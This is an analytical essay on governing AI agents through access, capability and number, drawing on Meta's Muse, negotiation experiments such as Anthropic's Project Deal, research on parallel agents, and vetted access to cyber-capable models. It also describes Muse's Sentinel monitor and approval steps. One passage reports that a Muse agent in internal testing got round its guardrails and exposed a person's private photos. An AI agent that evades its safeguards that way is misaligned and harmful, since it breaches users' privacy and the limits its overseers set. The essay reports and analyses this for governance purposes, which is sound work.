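# Governing AI agents by who can use them, how capable they are and how many are deployed

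## What AI agents are and what about them can be governed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal for someone by planning and taking a series of actions with little supervision. People use agents to return purchases, book travel, dispute bills and write software. Governments, agent developers and the online services on which agents act can all change how people use agents through three levers: access, capability and number. Access covers who may use an agent and which systems it may enter. Capability is how able the agent may be. Number is how many agents one person or organisation may run, or how much those agents may do.

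Anyone drafting a rule about AI agents first has to decide what counts as one. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, says there is no consensus definition. It relies instead on common features, namely that agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Definitions vary, and the OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares them feature by feature. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. It considers a system more agentic if its goals and surroundings are more complex, if it plans and adapts independently, and if it acts directly. A program that breaks into a computer network is therefore more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker. *Characterizing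 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also grades agents, using measures that include how complex a goal they can handle and how many kinds of task they can do. A rule for "agents" therefore needs a cut-off. A rule that names an action, such as making a payment or filing an application, avoids part of this difficulty.

### The model and the agent around it

An agent's model, usually a large language model trained on a vast body of writing, takes in text or images and produces text in reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools a model can use and the code that connects them to it. IMDA's longer list adds the written instructions that define the agent's role, a memory, protocols (shared formats for exchanging messages with tools and other agents), controls and activity logs.

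A dispute over a hospital bill illustrates the difference between a chatbot and an agent. Business Today's *Claude AI helps US family slash $195,000 hospital bill to $33,000* reports second-hand that a family gave an itemised invoice to Claude, a chatbot. Claude flagged possible duplicate charges and overlapping services and helped draft the letters. The family made the appeal themselves, and after several rounds of discussion the hospital cut the balance to about $33,000. An agent built on the same model could have sent the letters and phoned the billing office.

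The same model can therefore be used in both a nearly harmless agent and a risky one. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide how to proceed. An agent that can only read a company's database has a small action-space, even if its model could do much more with other tools. If the agent is given a browser, it can do nearly anything a person can do by clicking and typing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that a safe model is not enough, because the agent's prompts, tools and environment need safe design too. A regulator who tests only the model, without its tools, may miss most of what the agent can do.

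### One internet bill, from instruction to result

Suppose a customer thinks her internet provider charges too much and asks Muse, the consumer agent Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, to deal with it. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) lists what she would see, and *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the underlying system.

She first connects her email account and chooses whether Muse may only read her mail or also send it. Then she types her instruction as she would message a friend.

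The model, Muse Spark, turns the instruction into steps: find the latest bill, look up the provider's current plans, compare them, contact the provider. A program around the model, called the harness, passes each step to a tool such as the browser or the mail connection and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. This takes computing power in more than one place. The harness, the browser and the customer's files sit on a virtual machine, a private simulated computer in Meta's cloud, and that machine sends data out when the model has to run.

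A second agent, the Sentinel, works on the same machine behind a partition, and no request reaches the internet without its approval. The customer's passwords stay in a store that Muse can use but cannot read. Muse keeps working after she closes the app, but it stops for her permission before it sends an email or buys anything, and she can inspect a record of everything it has done. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes a columnist's real bill, for which Muse found a similar, cheaper plan at the same provider and asked whether to phone the service line and request the retention team. An AI system may well answer such a call, since businesses put agents on their phone lines too, as PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* points out.

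IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, from tightest to loosest: a person must approve every action, must approve at significant steps, must approve only at critical steps or failures, or may check the logs afterwards. Meta's description of Muse fits the second. Few consumers seem ready for much less oversight. ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI help you in your encounters with customer service?* reports a survey of 1,000 Americans by Capacity, a company that sells customer service automation. In the survey, 35% had used an agent for a service request at least once, but only 14% would trust one with a whole interaction.

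Most of this is a developer's description of its own product. Meta employees who tested Muse reported mixed results in internal posts that Reuters saw around the launch. According to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*, one post described an agent that got round its guardrails and exposed a person's private photos when asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. Sheasha also expects mistakes and presents the partitions as a way to limit the damage. Permissions reduce what an agent can do by accident, but they may not always hold.

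### Availability, quality and quantity

Another customer with the same complaint might have a better agent, fifty agents or none. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, revised August 2026) sets out a framework for such differences. It defines agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to agents, or agents of unequal quality and number. The paper also proposes a research agenda, but it contains no tested set of rules, so it is not evidence that a particular cap or threshold works.

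Availability has two layers, structural availability and accessibility. An agent is structurally available to a person if a company sells it where they live, the law permits it and the necessary infrastructure is in place. It is accessible if the person can use it in practice, which depends on its price, languages and design and on the person's own skill. When Muse launched only in the United States, it was structurally unavailable in Canada. It was also inaccessible to Americans who found the app too confusing to use, and a different launch plan would not have helped them. Low use does not always indicate a barrier, because some people prefer not to use an agent.

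Quality has five components in the framework. Core intelligence is the ability to reason, plan and solve problems, and knowledge of the world, and it depends mostly on the model. Speed depends on the computing power behind the agent, and reliability is how consistently the agent performs across tasks. Tool use is the ability to reach and work with outside systems such as databases and payment services. Disposition is how the agent tends to behave. An aggressive agent, for example, may haggle well but do badly on a help desk. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. The components can also vary independently, so agents may differ widely in which systems they can log in to even when access to a clever model is cheap. A threshold based only on core intelligence would miss that difference.

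Quantity is the number of agents that a user can run. Multiple agents can try different routes to a goal at once, and Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones. Several limited agents sometimes beat one stronger agent, particularly when they differ in model, tools or role. Near-copies tend to duplicate one another's output, so the benefit of adding more can fall sharply. Anyone who can afford many varied agents can therefore get around a limit on capability alone, while a limit on number may do little to constrain someone with a thousand identical agents. Two people with the same agents can also get very different value from them, depending on what each person knows.

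Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier gaps in technology. The first is that one person can delegate tasks to many agents at once. This is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, one user saved about 40 minutes when an agent booked an appointment with her electric company. A person would need about 133 hours, more than three working weeks, to do 200 such errands, but someone with 200 agents could start them all in the same minute.

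The second reason is that agents, unlike tools such as spreadsheets, compete directly with each other. When a customer's agent phones a provider's agent to bargain, the user with the weaker agent may lose money. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) finds some early evidence of such losses, and experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal are relevant to the question. The paper leaves open whether these losses are worse than the inequalities people already live with, and it stresses that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users.

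Competition between AI agents is only partly new. Pricing programs competed with one another before anyone built agents on language models, and Sharp and colleagues cite a study in which such programs learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. General-purpose agents extend this competition to phone calls, applications and most other things people do through a screen.

### Who can pull which lever

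Availability corresponds to the access lever, quality to capability and quantity to number. Four kinds of actor have some hold on each.

| | Access | Capability | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Choose countries, prices and customers | Choose the model and tools in each tier | Limit or charge for parallel agents |
| Computing providers | Accept or refuse customers | Set the speed and hardware on offer | Limit how much computing power one customer rents |
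| Platforms | Admit or block agents | Decide which data and functions agents can reach | Limit accounts, or actions per account |
| Governments | License, ban or subsidise use | Set thresholds, restrict chip exports | Impose caps, or oblige platforms to do so |

Developers have the most direct control as long as they run the model themselves. Meta gives away a basic version of Muse and charges $20 or $100 a month for heavier use, so its prices limit how much people use it. A developer gives up much of this control by publishing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Sharp and colleagues point out that computing power and engineering skill then become the scarce inputs. Companies that rent out computing power therefore gain influence.

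Platforms are the shops, banks, social networks and government portals on which agents act, and some already restrict agents' access. CBS News names Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase among the businesses that have banned agents from carrying out transactions for consumers. Neale Mahoney, a Stanford economist, told CBS News that firms have an incentive to ban agents because agents make it harder for them to raise revenue. These bans restrict access, but customers experience them as a loss of quality, because an agent that cannot access their bank works poorly for banking. Some users can get around the bans. Wajo, the company behind one agent, keeps human assistants on call to finish a job when an institution blocks the software.

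A platform that cannot tell whose agents are using it can block all agents or admit them all, but it cannot count how many belong to one person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared technical systems outside the agents that would attribute actions to a user or company, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Any cap on the number of agents per person depends on something like this attribution.

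Governments act mostly through the other three. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) says British regulators wrote to ministers in November 2026 that firms should meet legal requirements before they launch a personal agent and reassess it whenever the product changes. Reassessment matters because an update can add a data source or remove an approval step, which in effect creates a different agent under the same name. Meta amended its consumer terms after talks with the competition authority and agreed to voluntary monitoring with the data protection regulator. The financial regulator looks at which activities an agent performs, so it largely avoids the argument over definitions. Governments also influence capability indirectly, through export controls on advanced chips.

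### Preventing harm and preventing unfair advantage

People often conflate two reasons for governing agents. The first is to prevent harm. CSET's list includes more serious accidents, misuse by scammers and cybercriminals, and confusion over who is responsible. The second is to stop some people from gaining an unfair advantage, which also requires someone to decide which advantages are unfair. Societies already let the rich hire better lawyers, and Sharp and colleagues leave open whether the standard for agents should be stricter.

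One rule can sometimes prevent both harm and unfair advantage. Suppose a ministry consults the public on a new regulation and 2,000 people reply. One company then has 500 agents file 40 comments each under invented names, so it accounts for 20,000 of the 22,000 comments, or about 91%. This does harm because officials can no longer tell what the public thinks, and it gives the company an unfair advantage by drowning out everyone else. A limit of one comment per person would address both problems, if the ministry can check which commenters are people.

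The aims of preventing harm and widening access conflict over an agent that can break into computer networks. Criminals could use it to attack, and a security team could use it to find holes in its own systems before attackers do. A government worried about harm would restrict it to vetted organisations. Large banks would probably pass the vetting, but a small clinic might never apply and would then defend itself with a weaker agent. Opening access to everyone would remove the clinic's disadvantage but also give criminals the stronger agent. Universal basic agency, the idea that justice entitles everyone to a usable agent, supports wider access. Caps on the strongest users would instead narrow the gap by limiting what those users can do, at some risk to innovation.

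Rule-makers need to decide which aim comes first before they can know what to measure. If the aim is to reduce harm, they can start by counting incidents. If it is to limit unfair advantage, Sharp and colleagues propose tracking the use of agents by income and region, and comparing how free and premium agents perform on the same tasks. They describe automated negotiation and large-scale delegation as largely unmeasured. Basic information about the market is also limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products, and its compilers started it because they found no clear answers about who develops the most influential agents or where people deploy them.

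## Testing whether better or more numerous agents give their users an advantage

Restricting strong agents, or limiting how many each person may run, takes something useful away from users. A government should know whether unequal access to agents produces unequal results before it imposes such limits in the name of fairness. The best evidence comes from negotiation, where researchers can give people different agents and compare the prices they get. The evidence on whether having more agents helps is less direct, because most of it comes from tests in which agents answer questions or write software.

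### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for one week in December 2025. The company recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the volunteers could not step in.

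Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every participant had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People later met and exchanged the goods from only one market, which was all-Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent. Agents in that market struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items.

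The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
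| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median item cost $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the seller's gain was about 22% of the median price or 13% of the mean. The gap could be much wider for individual items. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent asked less for the same ruby, was negotiated down and sold it for $35. The price estimates compare the same item across markets, but the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic warns that if Opus agents also found better opportunities, the figures may overstate the effect of the model. A narrower comparison, limited to the 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, gave a difference of $3.64 in favour of Opus.

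Participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what their Opus agent had bought and sold, and 11 preferred the Haiku result. This is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to pass the usual 5% test. Deals that were lopsided in opposite directions could also average out to 4. Still, I would not expect regulators to learn of this kind of disadvantage from complaints, since users rarely see the price that a better agent would have obtained.

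Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their initial asking prices were about $26 higher, and most of the $6 gap disappeared once the analysts accounted for that.

The 69 participants were randomly assigned to models, so the differences between Opus and Haiku users in the mixed markets probably came from the models and not from the people. A self-selected group can support that conclusion, but it can't show how large the effect would be among other people. These participants worked for Anthropic, spent money it had given them and traded with colleagues. One told Claude that he wanted to come across as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, and the gap might be wider if a company were trying to extract as much as it could from strangers. In a shop with fixed prices,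 there might be no gap. Rule-makers should take the direction of the effect seriously, but they should not use the dollar figures in an impact assessment.

### Negotiations between assigned pairs

In Project Deal, the agents looked for their own trading partners. Two other studies paired a buyer agent with a seller agent and had them bargain over one deal at a time, a setup that is less realistic but much easier to control.

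Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, paired nine models in every combination to negotiate sales of 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. Changing the buyer's model while GPT-3.5 was the seller moved it by only 2.6 points. Within one family of models, the larger versions got better deals as both buyer and seller.

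The researchers also estimated how much money a user loses by having a weak agent. Their baseline was negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer. When they replaced one copy with a weaker model, weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. Houses dominate these averages (the mean baseline payment was $1.42 million), so the percentages may not apply to cheaper goods such as phones or sofas.

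More surprisingly, buyer agents bargained less hard when they had larger budgets, and the average discount varied by nearly nine points across budget levels. Telling an agent that its user is rich may therefore waste part of the advantage that the user paid for.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 business contract negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and total price of a wholesale order, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. The main measure was how the two sides divided the surplus, meaning the total profit from the deal.

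One pair of results seems to show that a better agent does worse. When GPT-5.2 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 37.9% of the surplus. When GPT-5-mini, a less capable model, bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 41.9%. But this comparison changes both agents at once, and the GPT-5.2 buyer faced a tougher seller. The mixed pairings make it possible to change one side at a time:

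| Buyer's share of the surplus | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Upgrading the buyer raises its share by 2.7 points against the strong seller and by 10.4 points against the weak one. Upgrading the seller lowers the buyer's share by 14.4 points when the buyer is strong and by 6.7 points when it is weak. The more capable model therefore took more in either role. Someone who tested each model only against a copy of itself could easily conclude the opposite about buyers, because upgrading both sides lowers the buyer's share by 4 points.

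General capability predicted bargaining results less well between companies. When the three companies' flagship models bargained with one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9% of the surplus as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27.3%. Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's bargaining style can outweigh capability. I think the evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that models in the same tier can bargain very differently, because no match set a small model from one company against a large one from another. A regulator that wants to know how an agent negotiates therefore has to test it in negotiations.

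### Reading the three experiments together

| | Anthropic | Zhu and colleagues | Liang and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Colleagues' belongings | Consumer products and houses | Wholesale orders |
| Partners | Agents find their own | Researchers assign pairs | Researchers assign pairs |
| Private information | Each side's price limits | Seller's cost, buyer's budget | Buyer's demand |
| Models | Two, from one company | Nine, from three companies | Nine, from three companies |
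| Main measure | Price and number of deals | Discount from the retail price | Share of the surplus |

All three studies found that, among models from the same company, the more capable model got better terms for its user. Their results differ mostly on whether the buyer's or the seller's model matters more. In Project Deal the effects for buyers and sellers were nearly equal, while Zhu and colleagues found a large difference.

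The results may differ partly because of what each side knows. A seller who knows both the cost and the retail price has a margin to defend, and a weak seller may concede it to almost any buyer. The choice of models could also matter, since nine models that include some very weak sellers will produce a wider range of results than two fairly recent ones. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes.

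The studies also appear to conflict on whether instructions matter. Aggressive instructions did almost nothing in Project Deal, but in the wholesale study a setting called patience affected the split more than the choice of model did. This setting is a number that represents how much each side loses from delay, and both agents knew both numbers. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer was the impatient side to about 67% when the seller was. Unlike a request to "negotiate hard", which changes an agent's tone, patience changes what the agent gains by holding out. If real agents respond to such settings in the same way, a skilled user of a cheap agent could get a better deal than an unskilled user of an expensive one.

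Rule-makers should also ask whether a better agent takes value from someone else or creates it. A higher price for the same ruby only moves money from the buyer to the seller. But the flagship models in the wholesale study also found better contracts, capturing 98.9% of the possible surplus against 91.0% for the least capable tier. The flagships also took longer to agree, so that benefit depended on delay causing little loss. After Liang and Xu subtracted the loss from delay, the two tiers were practically level, at 65.3% and 65.4%.

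Weak agents also hurt their users even when the opponent isn't strong. The least capable tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagships never did. In the consumer study, one small model exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases. Weakening the strongest agents would not prevent these losses, but a simple program that checks each deal against the user's limit might prevent most of them.

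### What parallel attempts can add

None of the three experiments gave one person several agents. The usual argument that number matters starts from probability. Suppose that one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a strong agent succeeds half the time and a weak one succeeds 10% of the time, seven weak agents together roughly match the strong one. The chance that all seven fail is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so at least one succeeds about 52% of the time.

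| Agents run in parallel | Weak agents, 10% each | Strong agents, 50% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 88% |
| 7 | 52% | 99% |
| 22 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

If a weak attempt costs less than a seventh of a strong one, the weak agents are also cheaper. But using many weak agents only narrows the gap between users up to a point. As the right-hand column shows, someone who can afford seven strong agents pulls far ahead again. Very weak agents are a poor substitute, since it takes 69 agents with a 1% success rate to match one strong agent.

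The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely, and if someone or something can tell which attempt succeeded.

### Copies of an agent fail together

How much extra copies of the weak agent help depends on how its successes are spread across tasks. If its average success rate of 10% comes from a 10% chance on every task, seven copies will succeed on about 52% of tasks. If it always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and always fails on the rest, seven copies will still succeed on only 10%. Real cases usually lie in between. For example, an agent that can never do half the tasks and has a 20% chance on each of the others also averages 10%. Seven copies of it will succeed on about 40% of tasks, and no number of copies will succeed on more than 50%.

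*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) generalizes this. If θ is the chance of success on a particular task, the true success rate after n attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − θ)^n over all tasks. When θ varies between tasks, this rate is lower than the one obtained by putting the average θ into the simple formula, 1 − (1 − θ)^n. The simple formula therefore gives an upper bound, and using it as a forecast exaggerates what a large number of agents can do.

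The formula can greatly exaggerate the benefit of more attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports repeated attempts by eight models at two-part reasoning problems. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 19.6% of the problems in one attempt and 38.4% in 128 attempts. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, gives 48% after only three.

Recent agents show the same pattern on practical work. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software tasks that they carry out through a computer's screen. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 29 game-development tasks (37.9%) on its first attempt. A second attempt brought the total to 17, close to what the formula gives, but a third brought it only to 18, compared with the 22 the formula predicts. The agent solved ten of those 18 tasks on every attempt, so repeating them could not raise the total.

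Greater numbers can still make up for a small gap in quality. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested agents on 250 software-security tasks and gave each agent four attempts per task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate on a single attempt was 6.6 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but over four attempts it completed 73.6% of the tasks at least once, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra gained little from repeated attempts because its results were more consistent. It passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on only 44, compared with 92 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An owner of the weaker agent could therefore match the stronger one by paying for more attempts, provided that a test exists to identify a repair that works.

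Combining different agents helped more than repeating one. Claude Opus 5.5, the agent with the widest coverage, completed 198 of the 250 tasks in at least one of its four attempts. Adding Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon, with four attempts each, raised the total to 226. The trio's advantage is slightly overstated because it had 12 attempts per task rather than four. Still, agents differed in which tasks they solved. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

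Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined this effect under tighter control in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They assembled teams of 2 to 16 agents from three small open-weight models and gave them seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, logic and medicine. The agents either voted on an answer or debated it over four rounds. Some teams consisted of identical agents, while others mixed models or "personas" (instructions to answer as, for example, a careful logician).

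Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and mixed teams at about eight. Two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7% by voting, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents. Varying only the persona helped much less, since teams that shared a model needed eight agents with different personas to match the 16 identical ones.

Their theory replaces the number of agents with K, the number of effectively different sources of evidence among them. Under simplified assumptions, the remaining uncertainty about the answer is at most (1 − α)^K times the initial uncertainty, where α is the chance that a new source supplies something the others missed. This bound has the same form as the formula for parallel attempts, but adding a perfect copy of an agent does not increase K.

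The comparison of two mixed agents with 16 identical ones may overstate the benefit of diversity, because the score for identical teams is an average over three models, including the worst. A sensible user would choose the best model, and the mixed pair might compare less well with a team built from it. Yang and colleagues also tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The results from *CWE-bench* suggest that diversity still matters among current agents, but they cannot confirm that two different agents perform as well as 16 identical ones.

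### Recognising the right answer

Software is a favourable case for large numbers of agents, because a computer can run a test and discard every repair that fails. Without such a test, someone has to choose among the attempts, and the advantage may disappear. If the seven weak agents from the earlier example choose an answer by majority vote, the chance that four or more are right is only about 0.3%, even though at least one is right 52% of the time. A vote works well if each agent is usually right, or if the wrong answers vary enough that the right one still gets the most votes.

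In early work on voting, *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, 2024) sampled many answers from the same model and took the most common one. With 15 to 20 samples, models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo reached about the same accuracy as stronger models. The tests used 2023-era models answering questions, and later work has found clearer limits to voting. In *EMS* (2026), a study of voting on difficult science questions, enlarging the pool from 9 to 13 agents raised accuracy by 1.52% and computation by 29.9%.

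More votes can even lower an agent's success rate when it has to act. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes a test in which a web-browsing agent generated several possible next steps and took the most popular one. On one set of tasks, its success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20. Similar actions worded differently probably split the vote, so a worse action could win.

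Many uses of agents fall between these cases. An agent that looks for the cheapest internet contract returns a price that anyone can check. A person with ten draft letters disputing a hospital bill cannot easily tell which will persuade the hospital. Sending all ten would not solve the problem, because the hospital would recognise the repetition and the attempts would no longer be independent. I suspect that running many agents gives the largest advantage where failed attempts do little harm and other people's responses show which attempt succeeded, as when someone sends hundreds of job applications and needs only one offer.

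### Teams with a division of labour

Agents can also divide a task among themselves. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a team of agents from models with 8 billion parameters. One agent planned the work and instructed three specialists, which searched the web, wrote code and read files. They compared the team with a single agent that used the same tools directly and ran on a model four times larger.

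| Score (%) | Team of 8B agents | Same 8B model alone | 32B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 23.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 55.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 58.6 | 45.5 | 60.1 |
| Questions needing several searches (MuSiQue) | 14.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

In these runs the planner, or the single agent, wrote out its reasoning before acting. The team won clearly in mathematics, tied on assistant tasks and lost on the other three. When the planner did not reason first, the team's score on the assistant tasks fell to 12.7%. Replacing the specialists with much smaller or larger versions hardly changed the score when the planner reasoned first. Sharp and colleagues cite this study to support their view that several limited agents can beat a more advanced one. The study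 supports this at least in mathematics, but the gain seems to come from good planning and not from the number of agents as such.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) raises another doubt about counting agents. It compared teams of agents that all ran on the same model with a single agent that played every role in turn within one conversation. The single agent did about as well on most of seven public benchmarks. On a set of programming problems, for example, one workflow scored 91.6% with separate agents and 92.1% with one. There were exceptions, such as questions that require several facts, where the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4 with a single agent. The single agent was usually cheaper because it did not have to process the same text again for each role, although for the main model the researchers estimated these savings rather than measuring them.

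One agent playing five roles can be almost equivalent to five agents playing one role each. A limit on the number of agents would treat them differently, and a developer could comply by merging the roles into one agent with little loss of performance. Independent attempts at a task are harder to merge because their value comes from following separate paths.

### Running the test in one market

A regulator could reuse the design of these experiments, but the results don't give it an estimate for its own market. The researchers did not measure what an ordinary customer gains from seven agents instead of one, and many of the models are already out of date.

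Suppose a consumer authority wants to know whether better or more numerous agents get people cheaper internet contracts. It could recruit households that resemble the country's customers and randomly assign each one to use one basic agent, seven basic agents, one strong agent or seven strong agents. Each agent would look for an offer in its own way, and a program would pick the cheapest contract that met the household's requirements. The authority would have to decide whether the seven agents share a model, because seven copies of one agent are a different treatment from seven different agents.

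The number of households needed depends on the smallest price difference that matters. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, comparing two groups requires about 16 × (s/d)² households in each, where s is the standard deviation of prices and d is the difference to detect. If monthly prices have a standard deviation of $12 and the authority cares about savings of $3, it needs about 16 × 16, or 256, households per group, which is a little over 1,000 across four groups. Halving the difference to $1.50 would quadruple these numbers. Showing that seven basic agents are as good as one strong agent takes even more households, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. To show that the two groups are within $1 of each other, the authority would need more than 2,000 households in each.

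Project Deal suggests a way to avoid harming people who are assigned the weaker agent. The authority can run several versions of each negotiation and let the household accept the best offer. This works only if providers treat each version as a separate customer, which may require their cooperation. Testing first with simulated providers would be cheaper and could reveal agents that exceed their budgets before any real customer relied on them.

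Besides the price, the authority should record which agent the provider used, since the seller's model may matter more than the buyer's, and what each household paid for its own agents. A saving of $3 a month is no advantage to someone who pays $20 a month for the agent, unless the agent is also useful for other things. The authority should also ask households how well they think they did and compare their answers with the prices, to find out whether it can rely on complaints.

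One household's gain may also be another's loss. If providers set aside a fixed amount for discounts, households with strong agents could claim most of it and leave less for everyone else. A test that gives strong agents to a few hundred scattered households would not reveal this. The authority could instead give them to 10% of participating households in some towns and 80% in others, then compare prices between the two groups of towns, both for households that received a strong agent and for those that did not. If the saving shrinks as more households get strong agents, a large part of the advantage comes from having a better agent than one's neighbours.

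The authority should decide before the test which results would lead to which action. If strong agents save $3 a month and extra basic agents save nothing, limiting the number of agents would not narrow the gap, and improving the basic agents would be more promising. If seven agents of either kind save far more than one, the authority has a reason to consider limiting the number. If the differences are smaller than the cost of enforcing a rule, it can leave this market alone and repeat the test when the agents change.

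## Deciding who may use the most capable agents

Some agents could do so much harm if misused that a developer or government will limit who may use them. Whoever sets the limits must identify the harm they want to prevent and choose whom to admit. They must then verify applicants, decide how much access each group gets, monitor use, hear from people they refused, and widen or withdraw access as circumstances change. The best-documented examples come from computer security. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran programmes in 2026 that gave vetted users access to their strongest hacking models, and both had changed those programmes substantially by November.

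### Naming the harm

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws without human steering and wrote many exploits, which are working methods of attack. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that some security experts were less alarmed, arguing that many flaws found with AI are neither new nor easy to exploit.

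Some hacking is legitimate, as when a bank pays a penetration tester to break into its network. The tester may type the same request as a criminal, but the two differ in who they are, what they intend and whether the system's owner has agreed. A filter that reads only the request cannot reliably tell them apart, which is the main reason to vet users.

Some uses should be banned for everyone, including vetted users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* bars every user from mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service with traffic) and extortion. A rule-maker therefore needs one list of uses allowed only for vetted users and another of uses banned for everyone.

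### The case for giving defenders a head start

Differential access means giving defenders a stronger agent than everyone else gets, or giving them the same agent earlier. The argument for it is that attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and an attacker gains nothing by finding one that a defender has already fixed. If attackers will eventually get an equally good agent, defenders should use the time before then to fix as much as they can.

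Suppose a software company has 1,000 flaws that such an agent can find, and it gets the agent six months before attackers do. If its engineers can check and fix 100 flaws a month, 400 will remain when attackers get it, rather than the full 1,000 they would find without the company's head start. Giving the company ten times as many agents would change little if the engineers still had to check every repair. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this bottleneck. The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months, and the slow part became verifying, disclosing and patching them.

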